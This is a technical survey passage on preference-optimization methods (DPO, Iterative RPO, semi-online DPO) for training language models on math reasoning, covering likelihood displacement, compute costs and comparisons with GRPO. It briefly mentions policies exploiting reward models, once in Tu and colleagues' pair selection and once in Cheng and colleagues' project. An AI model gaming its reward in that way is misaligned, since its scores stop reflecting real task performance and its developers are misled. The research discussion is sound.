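The implicit reward is $\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. Substituting it for the learned score in the Bradley–Terry loss for reward models gives exactly the DPO loss, so DPO trains a reward model, and the same network serves as the policy. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, any reward function can take this form after a shift that depends only on the prompt. The shift changes neither the comparisons nor the best policy.

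Developers can also use the implicit reward to score new responses. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) used it to rank new responses from two DPO-trained chat models, then ran DPO again on the best and worst response to each prompt. They mixed in some of the original human preference data, and the models' length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 8.0 and 9.4 percentage points. Like other learned reward models, the implicit reward favored longer responses. The ones it preferred were on average 1,031 characters longer than the ones it rejected, until the team added a length penalty.

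Implicit and separate reward models can behave differently even when trained on the same data with the same loss. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds using six language models. The implicit ones were usually less accurate on paraphrased or translated responses because they relied more on specific tokens. They matched or beat the separate ones on mathematics and code, which were absent from the training data.

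In another experiment, more relevant to reasoning, they trained a model to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. After training, the implicit reward ranked a valid cycle above an invalid one in 99.3% of test pairs, but the model could not generate a single valid cycle. A policy can therefore achieve a low DPO loss by learning to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones without learning to write correct ones.

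*Direct Preference Optimization* tested its method, DPO, on sentiment, summarization and dialogue, where many responses are acceptable. Later teams improved general instruction-following by repeating DPO over several rounds, but reported only modest gains or losses on reasoning tasks.

### Iterative RPO step by step

Pang and colleagues adapted repeated DPO to reasoning and called their method iterative reasoning preference optimization, or Iterative RPO. Their main experiment used Llama-2-70B-Chat, an open model Meta released in 2023, and the roughly 7,500 training problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems.

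At the start of each round, the current model, $M_t$, writes 30 solutions to every problem. A program extracts each final answer and marks the solution as right if the answer exactly matches the reference answer, without checking the working. This matching replaces the grading step in Self-Rewarding Language Models, a related method in which the model judges its own responses.

The program then forms ten pairs per problem by going through the lists of right and wrong solutions in parallel, returning to the start of a list when it reaches the end. If a problem has 24 right solutions and 6 wrong ones, the ten pairs use ten different right solutions and all six wrong ones, four of them twice. After the team removed overlong examples, each round had 55,000 to 60,000 pairs.

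The next model, $M_{t+1}$, starts as a copy of $M_t$ and trains on these pairs, with $M_t$ also serving as the reference policy. The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma(m)\;-\;\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|},$$

where $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the right solution. The added term is smaller when the right solution is more probable, and dividing by the length keeps long solutions from dominating it. Pang and colleagues tried several settings and chose $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. After training, $M_{t+1}$ writes new solutions to the same problems, and the cycle repeats.

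The added term distinguishes the two cases in the earlier example. Suppose the right solution has 100 tokens and an initial log-probability of −30. If its log-probability rises by 2 nats, the term is 0.28 and the total loss is 0.75. If it falls by 5 nats, the term is 0.35 and the total loss is 0.82. Training now favours making the right solution more probable.

Although the difference of 0.07 is small, the likelihood term gains influence relative to the DPO term as training continues. DPO raises the log-probability of the right solution with a gradient of $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, which starts at 0.05 and shrinks as the margin $m$ grows. The likelihood term adds a constant gradient of $\alpha/|y_w|$, or 0.01 for a solution of 100 tokens, and becomes the stronger of the two once the margin passes 2.2. For a solution of 1,000 tokens, the margin must pass 4.6, so the same $\alpha$ protects long chains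 of thought less.

### What the wrong solutions and the likelihood term contributed

Besides GSM8K, Pang and colleagues tested the method on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and MATH, a set of competition problems. The table gives the percentage of test questions each model answered correctly with a single response.

| Training of Llama-2-70B-Chat | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
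|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Fine-tuning on its right solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| Plain DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| Fine-tuning on its right solutions, then plain DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| Iterative RPO, round 1 | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| Iterative RPO, round 2 | 78.0 | 86.2 | 19.9 |
| Iterative RPO, round 3 | 81.1 | 86.7 | 20.8 |
| Iterative RPO, round 4 | 81.6 | – | – |

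The rise from 55.6% to 81.6% on GSM8K is the best-known result, but it took four rounds and the alternatives in the table had only one, so comparing single rounds is fairer. Fine-tuning on right solutions alone, which corresponds to the first round of STaR, reached 65.2%. Adding the wrong solutions and the DPO loss raised this to 73.1%. Removing the likelihood term, which leaves plain DPO on the same pairs, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points to 61.8%.

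Plain DPO achieved most of the first-round gain on ARC-Challenge but none on MATH, where the first round of Iterative RPO beat fine-tuning on right solutions by only 0.9 points. These results support using the two terms together, but how much each contributes depends on the task.

Sampling new solutions in each round helped more than making extra pairs from the old ones. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round on GSM8K raised accuracy from 73.1% to 74.8%, while a second round with newly sampled solutions raised it to 78.0%. The gains then shrank to 3.1 points in the third round and 0.5 in the fourth. Pang and colleagues thought this suggested an upper limit on what a model can learn from a fixed set of questions.

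The accuracy figures are now mainly of historical interest. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied iterative DPO to newer models, including Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has about a seventeenth as many parameters as Llama-2-70B but scored 84.6% on MATH-500 before any of their training. A method that helped a weak model learn basic problem-solving won't necessarily help as much with a model that has already had extensive reinforcement learning.

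Meta adopted the likelihood term soon after Pang's team published it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes DPO training with $\beta=0.1$ and a likelihood term weighted at 0.2. Meta added the term partly to stop the log-probability of chosen responses from falling. It also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better.

### Why right solutions lose probability

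In Pang and colleagues' GSM8K runs, the log-probabilities of right solutions fell under plain DPO, while the margin over wrong ones kept growing. The drop was larger when the model had first been fine-tuned on the right solutions. With the likelihood term, the log-probabilities of right solutions rose.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where training lowers both the preference loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) states that DPO tends to drive the probabilities of both responses towards zero, and cites 11 papers that report the effect.

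Part of the fall follows from the definition of KL divergence. *From r to Q* (2024) points out that, for responses sampled from the reference policy,

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big).$$

The right-hand side is negative whenever the two policies differ, so the reference policy's own responses lose log-probability on average. If developers have already fine-tuned the reference policy on the chosen responses, those responses are typical of its output, and the average drop applies to them. This fits the larger drop in Pang's experiment.

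But when the reference policy produces both right and wrong solutions, the identity can hold without the right ones losing probability. In the earlier example, the share of right answers rises from 20% to 65%, and every right solution becomes more probable by the same factor. Each right solution gains 1.18 nats and each wrong one loses 0.83, so the average change over the reference policy's solutions is −0.43, which is negative as the identity requires. Something else must therefore contribute to the fall in right solutions' probability under plain DPO.

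Lowering the probability of a wrong response can also make other responses less likely. Suppose the next token can be A, B or C, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and an update pushes down C. The network computes these probabilities from one raw score per token. A gradient step on C raises the other scores in proportion to their current probabilities, so A's score rises most. With a step size of 1, A goes to 71%, B to 26% and C to 3%. B loses probability even though the update targeted only C. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and uses it to explain unexpected behaviour when DPO trains on responses that the current policy did not write.

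If B is the chosen token in this toy case, the other half of the DPO update raises it to 56% in the same step, which more than makes up for the loss. Squeezing alone is therefore not enough to lower the chosen token's probability when both tokens compete at the same point in the text and the network can adjust each score separately.

Real networks can't adjust each score separately, because the same parameters produce the scores for every text. An update against a wrong solution therefore also affects right solutions that the network represents in a similar way. Razin and colleagues measured the similarity of a pair with a score built from hidden embeddings, the vectors in which the network encodes the text up to each token. If $H^{+}$ and $H^{-}$ are the sums of these vectors over the preferred and rejected responses, the score is

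$$\langle H^{+},H^{-}\rangle-\|H^{+}\|^{2}.$$

A high score means that the rejected response overlaps strongly with the preferred one. In their experiments, this score identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement, while other similarity measures did not. Displacement occurred even in models trained on a single prompt with one-token responses. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely.

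Two solutions to the same mathematics problem are likely to be very similar, because one model writes both. They may set up the problem identically and differ only in a late step. DPO then raises the probability of one and lowers the probability of the other, even though most of their text is the same. Meta noticed a simple version of this conflict with the formatting tokens that appear in every response, and left those tokens out of the DPO loss for Llama 3.

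Online training has the same problem, so fresh samples don't fully solve it. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that GRPO often lowers the probability of correct responses or barely raises it. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), a study of models that use search tools, shows mathematically that the problem worsens when right and wrong responses are very similar, or when a wrong response already had low probability under the policy. Such a wrong response produces a disproportionately large update.

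These explanations describe single updates, whose effects may not accumulate in a simple way. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) split each DPO update into the part that raises chosen responses and the part that lowers rejected ones, and measured whether each part moved the model towards the responses it would give at the end of training. On prompts like those in training, the raising part accounted for most of this movement throughout. On prompts from another data set, it did so only at first, and the lowering part accounted for most of the movement later. Their preference data came from general chat, so the pattern may differ for mathematics.

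Whether displacement does harm depends on which responses gain the lost probability. A right solution can lose 5 nats without lowering accuracy if other right solutions gain the probability it loses. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) links DPO's poor record on mathematics to the small number of correct responses that could gain this probability. The MATH results, where plain DPO left accuracy flat or lowered it, fit this account. On ARC-Challenge, right solutions barely gained probability under plain DPO, yet accuracy rose by five points. Developers therefore can't infer accuracy from the log-probabilities of the training solutions alone.

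The likelihood term reduces displacement but doesn't remove every harm that can accompany it. Yuan trained a four-billion-parameter model on questions about company filings with a similar combined loss. The probability of the chosen responses stayed roughly flat, and more than 96% of the growth in the margin came from lowering the probability of the rejected ones. Accuracy on extracting details from filings hardly changed, but accuracy on sorting queries into five categories fell by 30 points. Yuan didn't test the loss without the likelihood term, so we can't tell which part of it caused the drop. Most of the rejected responses were good answers that GPT-4o-mini had shortened and stripped of figures, so they differ from a model's own mistakes.

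Razin and colleagues found that choosing pairs more carefully can work better than changing the loss. They used DPO to train Llama-3-8B to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing pairs whose two responses were most similar prevented this drop more effectively than adding a likelihood term to the loss. This result is harder to apply to reasoning, where pairs of solutions that differ in one faulty step may be the most informative.

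### Where the known answers enter

Iterative RPO uses the reference answers to mark every solution in every round. On GSM8K it also uses human-written solutions, which are more expensive to collect than final answers. If none of the policy's 30 solutions to a problem is right, Pang and colleagues add the data set's human-written solution to the winners, so the policy learns from a complete worked solution that it didn't produce. Their comparison with other methods describes Iterative RPO as needing only final answers, which is true of the basic method but not of this experiment.

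ARC-Challenge has no written solutions, so a question that the model never answers correctly drops out. On every task, a question that the model always answers correctly also drops out, because there is no wrong solution to pair with a right one. For the same reason, GRPO gets no training signal from a group of solutions that are all right or all wrong. Such groups are less common with 30 samples than with 8, but a model that solves a question 95% of the time still gets all 30 right in 21% of rounds, and one that solves it 99% of the time does so in 74%.

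The supply of pairs therefore shrinks as the model improves. ARC yielded about 20,000 pairs in the first round, 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third, mainly because many questions no longer produced any wrong solutions. This happened even though the team sampled more randomly in the third round, as it did in the last two GSM8K rounds, hoping to get enough wrong solutions. Later methods are still limited to questions with both right and wrong solutions. *MDPO* (2025), which applies DPO to mathematics at several levels of detail, selects such questions on the grounds that they are harder and teach the model more.

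Sampling more solutions recovers some of the lost questions, but the extra pairs may not improve accuracy. Rao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with iterative DPO and varied the number of samples per question. Two samples gave 5,246 usable pairs and an average accuracy of 21.7% on five mathematics benchmarks. Sixteen samples gave 16,241 pairs and 20.7% accuracy.

Their reasons are that right answers found only after many attempts are more often lucky guesses, and that learning from a rare solution requires a larger change in the policy. Raising a success rate from 50% to 90% requires a KL divergence of at least 0.37 nats, while raising it from 6.25% to 90% requires at least 2.2 nats.

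Their alternative, PACE, uses the reference answer to correct wrong solutions. The policy writes two solutions to each question. If one is right and the other wrong, they form an ordinary pair, and if both are right, PACE discards the question. If both are wrong, PACE gives the policy a failed attempt and the reference answer, and the policy writes a corrected solution. PACE then deletes the final answer from the correction and checks whether the policy can reach it again from the remaining reasoning. Corrections that pass become the winners in new pairs, with the failed attempts as losers.

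PACE resembles STaR's use of the answer as a hint, but adds a check on the reasoning and a wrong solution for contrast. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it reached 22.2% accuracy with 6,197 pairs, in a fifth of the processing time that sixteen samples needed. It beat ordinary DPO with two samples by half a point, about the size of the variation between runs, so the saving in computation is better established than the gain in accuracy.

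Rao and colleagues also argue that a failed attempt and its correction make a good pair because they differ mainly at the error. The theory of displacement predicts that pairs this similar are the most likely to lower the probability of the right solution. PACE uses the plain DPO loss, and accuracy still rose from 17.9% to 22.2%, so any displacement did not outweigh the benefit. We can't tell from accuracy alone whether adding a likelihood term would have helped further.

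Repairing failures makes the method more dependent on known answers, because the policy now uses the answer to write some of its training solutions. Pang and colleagues list the basic dependence as a limitation, writing that the recipe "requires correct answers, and a clear metric" for comparing responses with them. They suggest that a more general reward model could grade the solutions instead.

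## What is saved, and what happens to accuracy

Training a model on its own graded solutions can save money in two ways. Grading against reference answers removes the need for a reward model, and training with DPO removes the need for online reinforcement learning. Papers often report the two savings together, but RLVR avoids only the reward model, and DPO on pairs chosen by a reward model avoids only online reinforcement learning.

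### Where the money goes

A developer pays to label a reward model's training examples, to train the model, and to run it on every response, and the amounts vary widely. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, trained reward models on a few tens of thousands of examples labelled by DeepSeek-V3, and describe the cost as relatively low. By their count, the developers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct used 618,000 examples and a 72-billion-parameter reward model. At two bytes each, those parameters alone take up 144 gigabytes of memory, nearly the capacity of two 80-gigabyte graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips on which most training runs).

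Online reinforcement learning takes a lot of memory and compute because it keeps several networks loaded and samples new responses throughout training. The survey *RLHF* (2025) attributes significant overhead to PPO's value model, which the other recipes below don't use.

| Recipe | Networks in memory | When the policy writes responses |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with a reward model | Policy, reference policy, value model, reward model | Throughout training |
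| GRPO with a reward model | Policy, reference policy, reward model | Throughout training |
| GRPO with a rule-based verifier | Policy, plus a reference policy if there is a KL penalty | Throughout training |
| DPO on the policy's own solutions | Policy, reference policy | Before each round |

Writing long responses usually takes more compute than learning from them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives unusually detailed figures for the Allen Institute for AI's open models of the same name. Reinforcement learning for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model used 20 eight-GPU machines to write responses and eight more to update the policy. The updating machines still spent 75% of their time waiting. Responses averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and in one representative run, updating took 125 of the 1,000 seconds in each training step.

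The DPO stage for the same model took about 18 hours on 64 GPUs for each learning rate the team tried, or at most 1,152 GPU-hours each. After the first release, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. That is nearly 100 times the DPO figure, but the ratio exaggerates the saving from DPO because it leaves out the compute used to generate the responses for DPO, and the longer run produced a better model.

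Software also greatly affects training time. Ettinger and colleagues made their system generate responses more than three times as fast, mainly by updating the policy's weights without stopping responses already in progress. This shortened a run of the 7-billion-parameter model from 15 days to six.

DPO still requires sampling when the model being trained writes the responses. In each of Tu and colleagues' rounds, sampling solutions took 2 to 2.5 hours and training on them took one hour. When a model acts in a software environment, GPUs may not be the bottleneck. In *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (2026), each round of GRPO took 60 to 105 minutes of sampling and 30 to 75 minutes of updating, and sampling speed depended on the containers and CPUs that ran the code.

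Developers still need an answer key, and preparing one takes work. For *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with NuminaMath, a public collection of mathematics problems. They removed proofs, which are hard to check by matching answers; multiple-choice questions, which a model can guess; and synthetic problems, whose answers may be wrong. This left 261,440 problems. For some of their programming questions, Ettinger and colleagues had a model write both a solution and tests, and kept a question only if the solution passed more than 80% of the tests.

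Many samples then contribute nothing to training. Roughly half of the mathematics problems in each batch that Lanchantin and colleagues used produced no usable pair. Before training the 7-billion-parameter model, Ettinger and colleagues sampled eight responses to every prompt to discard the prompts it already answered correctly more than 62.5% of the time. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) instead varies the number of samples per question, since eight can be too few for a hard question and more than an easy one needs.

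Checking an answer takes almost no compute when a program only compares two numbers. Code needs more, because the tests for one program can reach hundreds of megabytes, and using a model as the verifier also adds time. About a fifth of the training prompts for the Olmo 3 reasoning models were general chat, and a 32-billion-parameter model graded the responses. Training with mostly verifiable rewards can therefore still require running a large judge model.

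### One round of DPO with four kinds of marks

Tu and colleagues compared answer-marked pairs with pairs chosen by reward models, keeping the rest of the training the same. To prepare the reward models, they sampled four solutions to each training problem in GSM8K and MATH, and had DeepSeek-V3 label every step. They kept solutions with a right answer and no faulty step, or with a wrong answer and at least one faulty step. The policy then wrote eight solutions to each MATH training problem, and the team formed pairs in four ways:

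- With reference answers, they picked one right and one wrong solution at random.
- With an outcome reward model, they paired the highest-scoring solution with the lowest-scoring one.
- With a process reward model, they did the same, scoring each solution by its worst step.
- In a variant of the process method, they added pairs in which the rejected solution had a high score but a wrong answer, to keep the policy from exploiting the reward model.

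The table shows average accuracy on GSM8K, MATH-500 and two other mathematics benchmarks after one round of DPO.

| Source of the marks | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 56.7 | 49.0 | 25.4 |
| Reference answers | 63.0 | 53.7 | 25.7 |
| Outcome reward model | 62.2 | 54.1 | 25.4 |
| Process reward model | 62.8 | 53.9 | 26.4 |
| Process reward model with high-scoring wrong answers | 64.0 | 53.9 | 26.5 |

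The accuracy gain depended far more on the starting model than on the source of the grades. Every method added between 5.5 and 7.3 points to Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy, and the best reward-model method beat plain answer grading by only one point. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy barely changed under any of the methods.

These results show that a developer with reference answers loses little by skipping the reward model, but not that a reward model can replace the answers. Tu and colleagues used the answers to filter the training labels for both reward models and, in the best method, to find wrong solutions that scored highly.

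One round of DPO improved accuracy mostly by making Qwen2.5-7B more consistent on problems it could already solve sometimes. Its accuracy on MATH-500 with a single answer rose from 64.2% to between 73.6% and 75.8%. The share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts barely changed, from 87.8% to between 87.6% and 88.8%.

Tu and colleagues also retrained the process reward model on the policy's latest solutions, which took about 7,500 DeepSeek-V3 queries per round. The policy's average rose from 62.7 after the first round to 65.8 after the third. They didn't run three rounds with answer-marked pairs on the same model, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the better reward model rather than the extra rounds.

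### Six rounds of DPO against online reinforcement learning

The paper's best-known result comes from a stronger starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Tu and colleagues trained it for six rounds on pairs marked using reference answers, drawn from 8,000 of the harder MATH problems, and called the resulting model DPO-VP (for "verifiable pairs"). They compared it with SimpleRL-Zero and PURE-VR, which other teams had trained with online reinforcement learning from the same starting model on the same number of problems. PURE-VR comes from the project in which Cheng and colleagues saw a policy exploit their process reward model, but its own reward came only from checking answers.

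| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SimpleRL-Zero | PURE-VR | DPO-VP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 | 74.8 |
| Minerva Math | 15.4 | 33.5 | 36.8 | 35.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 25.6 | 37.6 | 41.9 | 36.9 |
| AMC 2023 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 60.0 | 67.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 20.0 | 26.7 |
| Average | 32.0 | 48.8 | 47.7 | 48.2 |
| GPUs | – | 32 H100 | 8 A100 | 4 A800 |
| Training time | – | 1.5 days | 1 day | Under 1 day |

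Tu and colleagues conclude that DPO matches the performance of reinforcement learning with far less computation. SimpleRL-Zero used 1,152 GPU-hours on H100s, and DPO-VP used fewer than 96 on A800s, which are slower chips. None of this saving comes from dropping a reward model, because SimpleRL-Zero didn't have one either.

PURE-VR is a fairer comparison for DPO-VP because the hardware is similar. The A800 is a version of the A100 with slower connections between chips. PURE-VR used 192 GPU-hours, and DPO cut that by a little more than half. The two reinforcement learning runs, PURE-VR and SimpleRL-Zero, differ by a factor of six in GPU-hours. Much of the gap between DPO-VP and SimpleRL-Zero therefore probably reflects how each team set up its training.

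A difference in accuracy is also hard to see in the five-test averages. The 2024 AIME has only 30 questions, so one question changes the average by 0.67 points, more than the gap between DPO-VP and SimpleRL-Zero. On the three larger benchmarks, DPO-VP averages 49.0, SimpleRL-Zero 49.4 and PURE-VR 52.8. "Comparable to reinforcement learning" is a reasonable description of DPO-VP next to SimpleRL-Zero, but PURE-VR, the run with similar hardware, scored almost four points higher on these larger tests.

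DPO-VP had nearly stopped improving after three rounds. Tu and colleagues then raised the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 and finally to 1.2, which made the samples more varied and brought further gains. They suggest that this variety explains why their model did slightly better than DPO-R1-Zero, another team's iterative DPO model, which averaged 47.0 after training on about 200,000 questions. They concede that in long, large-scale training, DPO "lacks exploration and sustained improvement potential". The evidence for the saving is therefore strongest for short runs on small models.

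### How often the policy needs fresh responses

Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta directly measured the effect of fresh responses. They generated responses with a copy of the policy, called the generator, and replaced it with the latest policy after every $s$ updates. Setting $s=1$ gives fully online training, and never replacing the generator gives offline training. They call values in between semi-online.

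All runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For mathematics, a program checked answers against reference answers. For general instructions, which have no reference answer, an eight-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed a pair. In the table, the first three columns give accuracy on mathematics, and the last two give instruction-following scores from GPT-4 judges.

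| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AMC 2023 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=5$ | – | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
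| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved a little over half of online DPO's gain on MATH-500. Replacing the generator every 100 updates recovered the rest. The standard errors on MATH-500 are more than a point, so the differences there are too small to rank the semi-online and online methods. On general instructions, online DPO scored higher than GRPO on one benchmark and lower on the other.

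Semi-online training should be faster than fully online training, because the generator can answer all the prompts for the next 100 updates in parallel, without waiting for the policy to change. Lanchantin and colleagues note that the speed-up depends on the software, and they don't report one. DPO also needs only two responses per question in memory during an update, while GRPO needs the whole group. But the policy may still have to generate many responses to get both a correct and an incorrect one.

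In Tu and colleagues' experiment, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned only to write its solutions in steps, hardly improved. But in the mathematics results, Meta's instruction-tuned version of the same model gained 11 points from online DPO. The two experiments also differ in data and method, but they suggest that a model's earlier training matters as much as its family.

DPO training sometimes diverged suddenly. On mathematics, keeping the reference policy fixed increased the risk that responses would become very short and validation scores would fall. Adding the likelihood term from Iterative RPO didn't help. Lanchantin and colleagues explain that the probability of correct solutions hadn't fallen much in their runs in the first place.

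Training on one kind of task didn't carry over well to the other. Training only on general instructions, with the reward model, lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training only on mathematics raised the AlpacaEval 2 score, as judged by GPT-4o, from 32.0 to just 36.2, while training on general instructions raised it to 62.8. Training on both, with the verifier for mathematics and the reward model for everything else, reached 57.3% on MATH-500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval 2.

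The order of training also mattered. Training on mathematics and then on general instructions gave 33.3% accuracy on MATH-500, while the reverse order gave 54.7%. A developer who wants a general assistant may therefore avoid the cost of a reward model for mathematics but still need one for other tasks.

### Why DPO and GRPO give similar results

The two algorithms look very different, but on right and wrong answers their updates can point the same way. In Bay and Yearick's formula, GRPO moves the policy along $\bar s_{+}-\bar s_{-}$, the average direction that favours right responses minus the one that favours wrong ones. For a single pair with margin $m$, DPO moves it by

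$$\frac{\beta}{1+e^{m}}\,(s_w-s_l),$$

where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the directions for the preferred and rejected response. If the reference policy is a fresh copy of the current one, the margin is 0 and the fraction is $\beta/2$. Averaging over every possible pair of right and wrong responses then gives

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,(\bar s_{+}-\bar s_{-}).$$

This is the same direction as GRPO's, with a different step size, provided that neither method adjusts for response length. A single random pair gives the same direction on average, but with more noise. The methods begin to differ as training continues from the same reference policy, because DPO gives less weight to pairs whose margin has already grown. They also weight questions differently, since GRPO takes larger steps on questions where right and wrong responses are about equally common.

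The calculation fits what Lanchantin and colleagues found when they tried to combine the methods. Averaging the DPO loss over all pairs for a question, instead of using one random pair, made no substantial difference. Neither did adding the GRPO loss on top. *AMIR-GRPO* (2026) also combines the two methods by adding a DPO-style preference term to GRPO.

Small groups of responses may be enough if the contrast between right and wrong matters most. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a paper, *It Takes Two*, in which GRPO with two responses per question matched or beat GRPO with 16 on most reasoning benchmarks. When one of the two responses is right and the other wrong, the right one gets an advantage of 1 and the wrong one gets −1.

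Two responses to the same question are often both right or both wrong, which leaves no contrast to train on. If the policy solves a question one time in twenty, two responses give a usable contrast 9.5% of the time, and eight give one 34% of the time. Per response, that is 4.8% with two and 4.2% with eight. A developer who samples two responses per question therefore needs more questions with known answers to fill a batch, but not more sampling.

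### Why a reward model can help without adding information

Grading new responses against an answer key adds information that a reward model trained on a fixed set of comparisons can't provide, because everything the model learned was already in those comparisons. Yet many studies have found that training a reward model and using it online works better than applying DPO directly to the same comparisons.

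Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, first proved that under ideal conditions, reinforcement learning with a separate reward model produces the same policy as DPO. The proof assumes that the reward model and DPO's implicit reward can express the same reward functions, and that training finds the exact optimum. Both methods then find the same best reward function, which reinforcement learning turns into the policy that DPO finds directly.

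In practice, they found that online training worked clearly better than offline training. They trained Pythia models, a family of small open language models, to summarize posts, using the same comparisons, starting model and DPO loss for both methods. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, and a reward model picked the best and worst as a pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, online training won more often. It also improved a policy that had already been through offline DPO.

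Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for the advantage. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the results, which suggests the extra samples didn't help just by making optimization easier. The advantage also remained when all the training comparisons came from a single policy, so it doesn't seem to come from reward models benefiting from more varied data than policies can use. Both versions used the same penalty to keep the policy near its starting point, so differences in that constraint couldn't explain the advantage either.

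Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn a simple rule for judging from relatively few comparisons, and reinforcement learning then only has to search policies that are optimal under some simple rule, whereas offline DPO searches all policies. DPO's implicit reward is also harder to learn because it has to assign a value to every token, while a separate reward model scores only the finished response.

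If this is right, the advantage of online training should vanish when judging a summary is as hard as writing one, and two experiments supported this. For two-word summaries, which take almost no planning to write, online training improved the win rate by about one percentage point at most. The other experiment scored summaries by their word overlap with one written by a person, and online training brought no improvement. A judge would have to know the person's summary to apply that score, and a policy that knew it could copy it.

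The evidence is consistent but comes from summarization with small models. One step in the argument is also open to doubt. Swamy and colleagues hold that fitting DPO's implicit reward amounts to learning to generate good responses, but in Razin and colleagues' experiment with Hamiltonian cycles, the implicit reward identified valid cycles almost perfectly while the model couldn't generate any.

For mathematics with known answers, the argument supports online training more strongly than reward models. The developer already has a simple and reliable rule for checking the final answer, and gains nothing by training a model to approximate it. A reward model could still help by assessing what the rule doesn't check, such as the quality of the steps.

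*G3PO* (2026) supports this possibility. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B and GRPO, adding a process reward model's score to the answer check brought little or no gain. Ranking responses by correctness first, and using the process score only to break ties, improved results on every benchmark and beat the best weighted sum by 1.5 to 4.2 points. Dropping the reward model can therefore reduce accuracy even when answers are available, though a developer has to combine the two signals carefully to benefit from keeping it.

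### Preference pairs in current recipes

Olmo 3's training still includes a preference stage, DPO, between fine-tuning on worked examples and reinforcement learning that uses mostly verifiable rewards. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a handbook for practitioners, presents the same sequence as the standard pipeline.

But the responses in the preference pairs for the Olmo 3 reasoning models came from other models. For 200,000 prompts, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred response from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, which has about a fiftieth as many parameters. This method, called delta learning, labels responses by the size of the model that wrote them, so it needs neither reference answers nor a reward model, though it does need a stronger model to write the preferred responses.

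The gain depended on training with both responses in each pair. When Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned an early 7-billion-parameter version on the preferred responses alone, its average on ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. They suspect that the model had already seen better examples than the preferred responses, so imitating them made it worse, but that it could still learn from the difference between good and bad responses.

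They also tested the preference and reinforcement learning stages separately on a 7-billion-parameter model, with 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

| Training after fine-tuning on worked examples | Average on ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 70.1 |
| DPO | 72.7 |
| RLVR | 71.9 |
| DPO, then RLVR | 74.1 |

Each score comes from one run, so DPO's 0.8-point lead over RLVR is weak evidence that DPO alone is better. Combining the two did best, and the team found no case where reinforcement learning let the model without DPO overtake the model with it. In the 32-billion-parameter chat model, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 12.7% to 35.2% with DPO and then to 67.8% with reinforcement learning.

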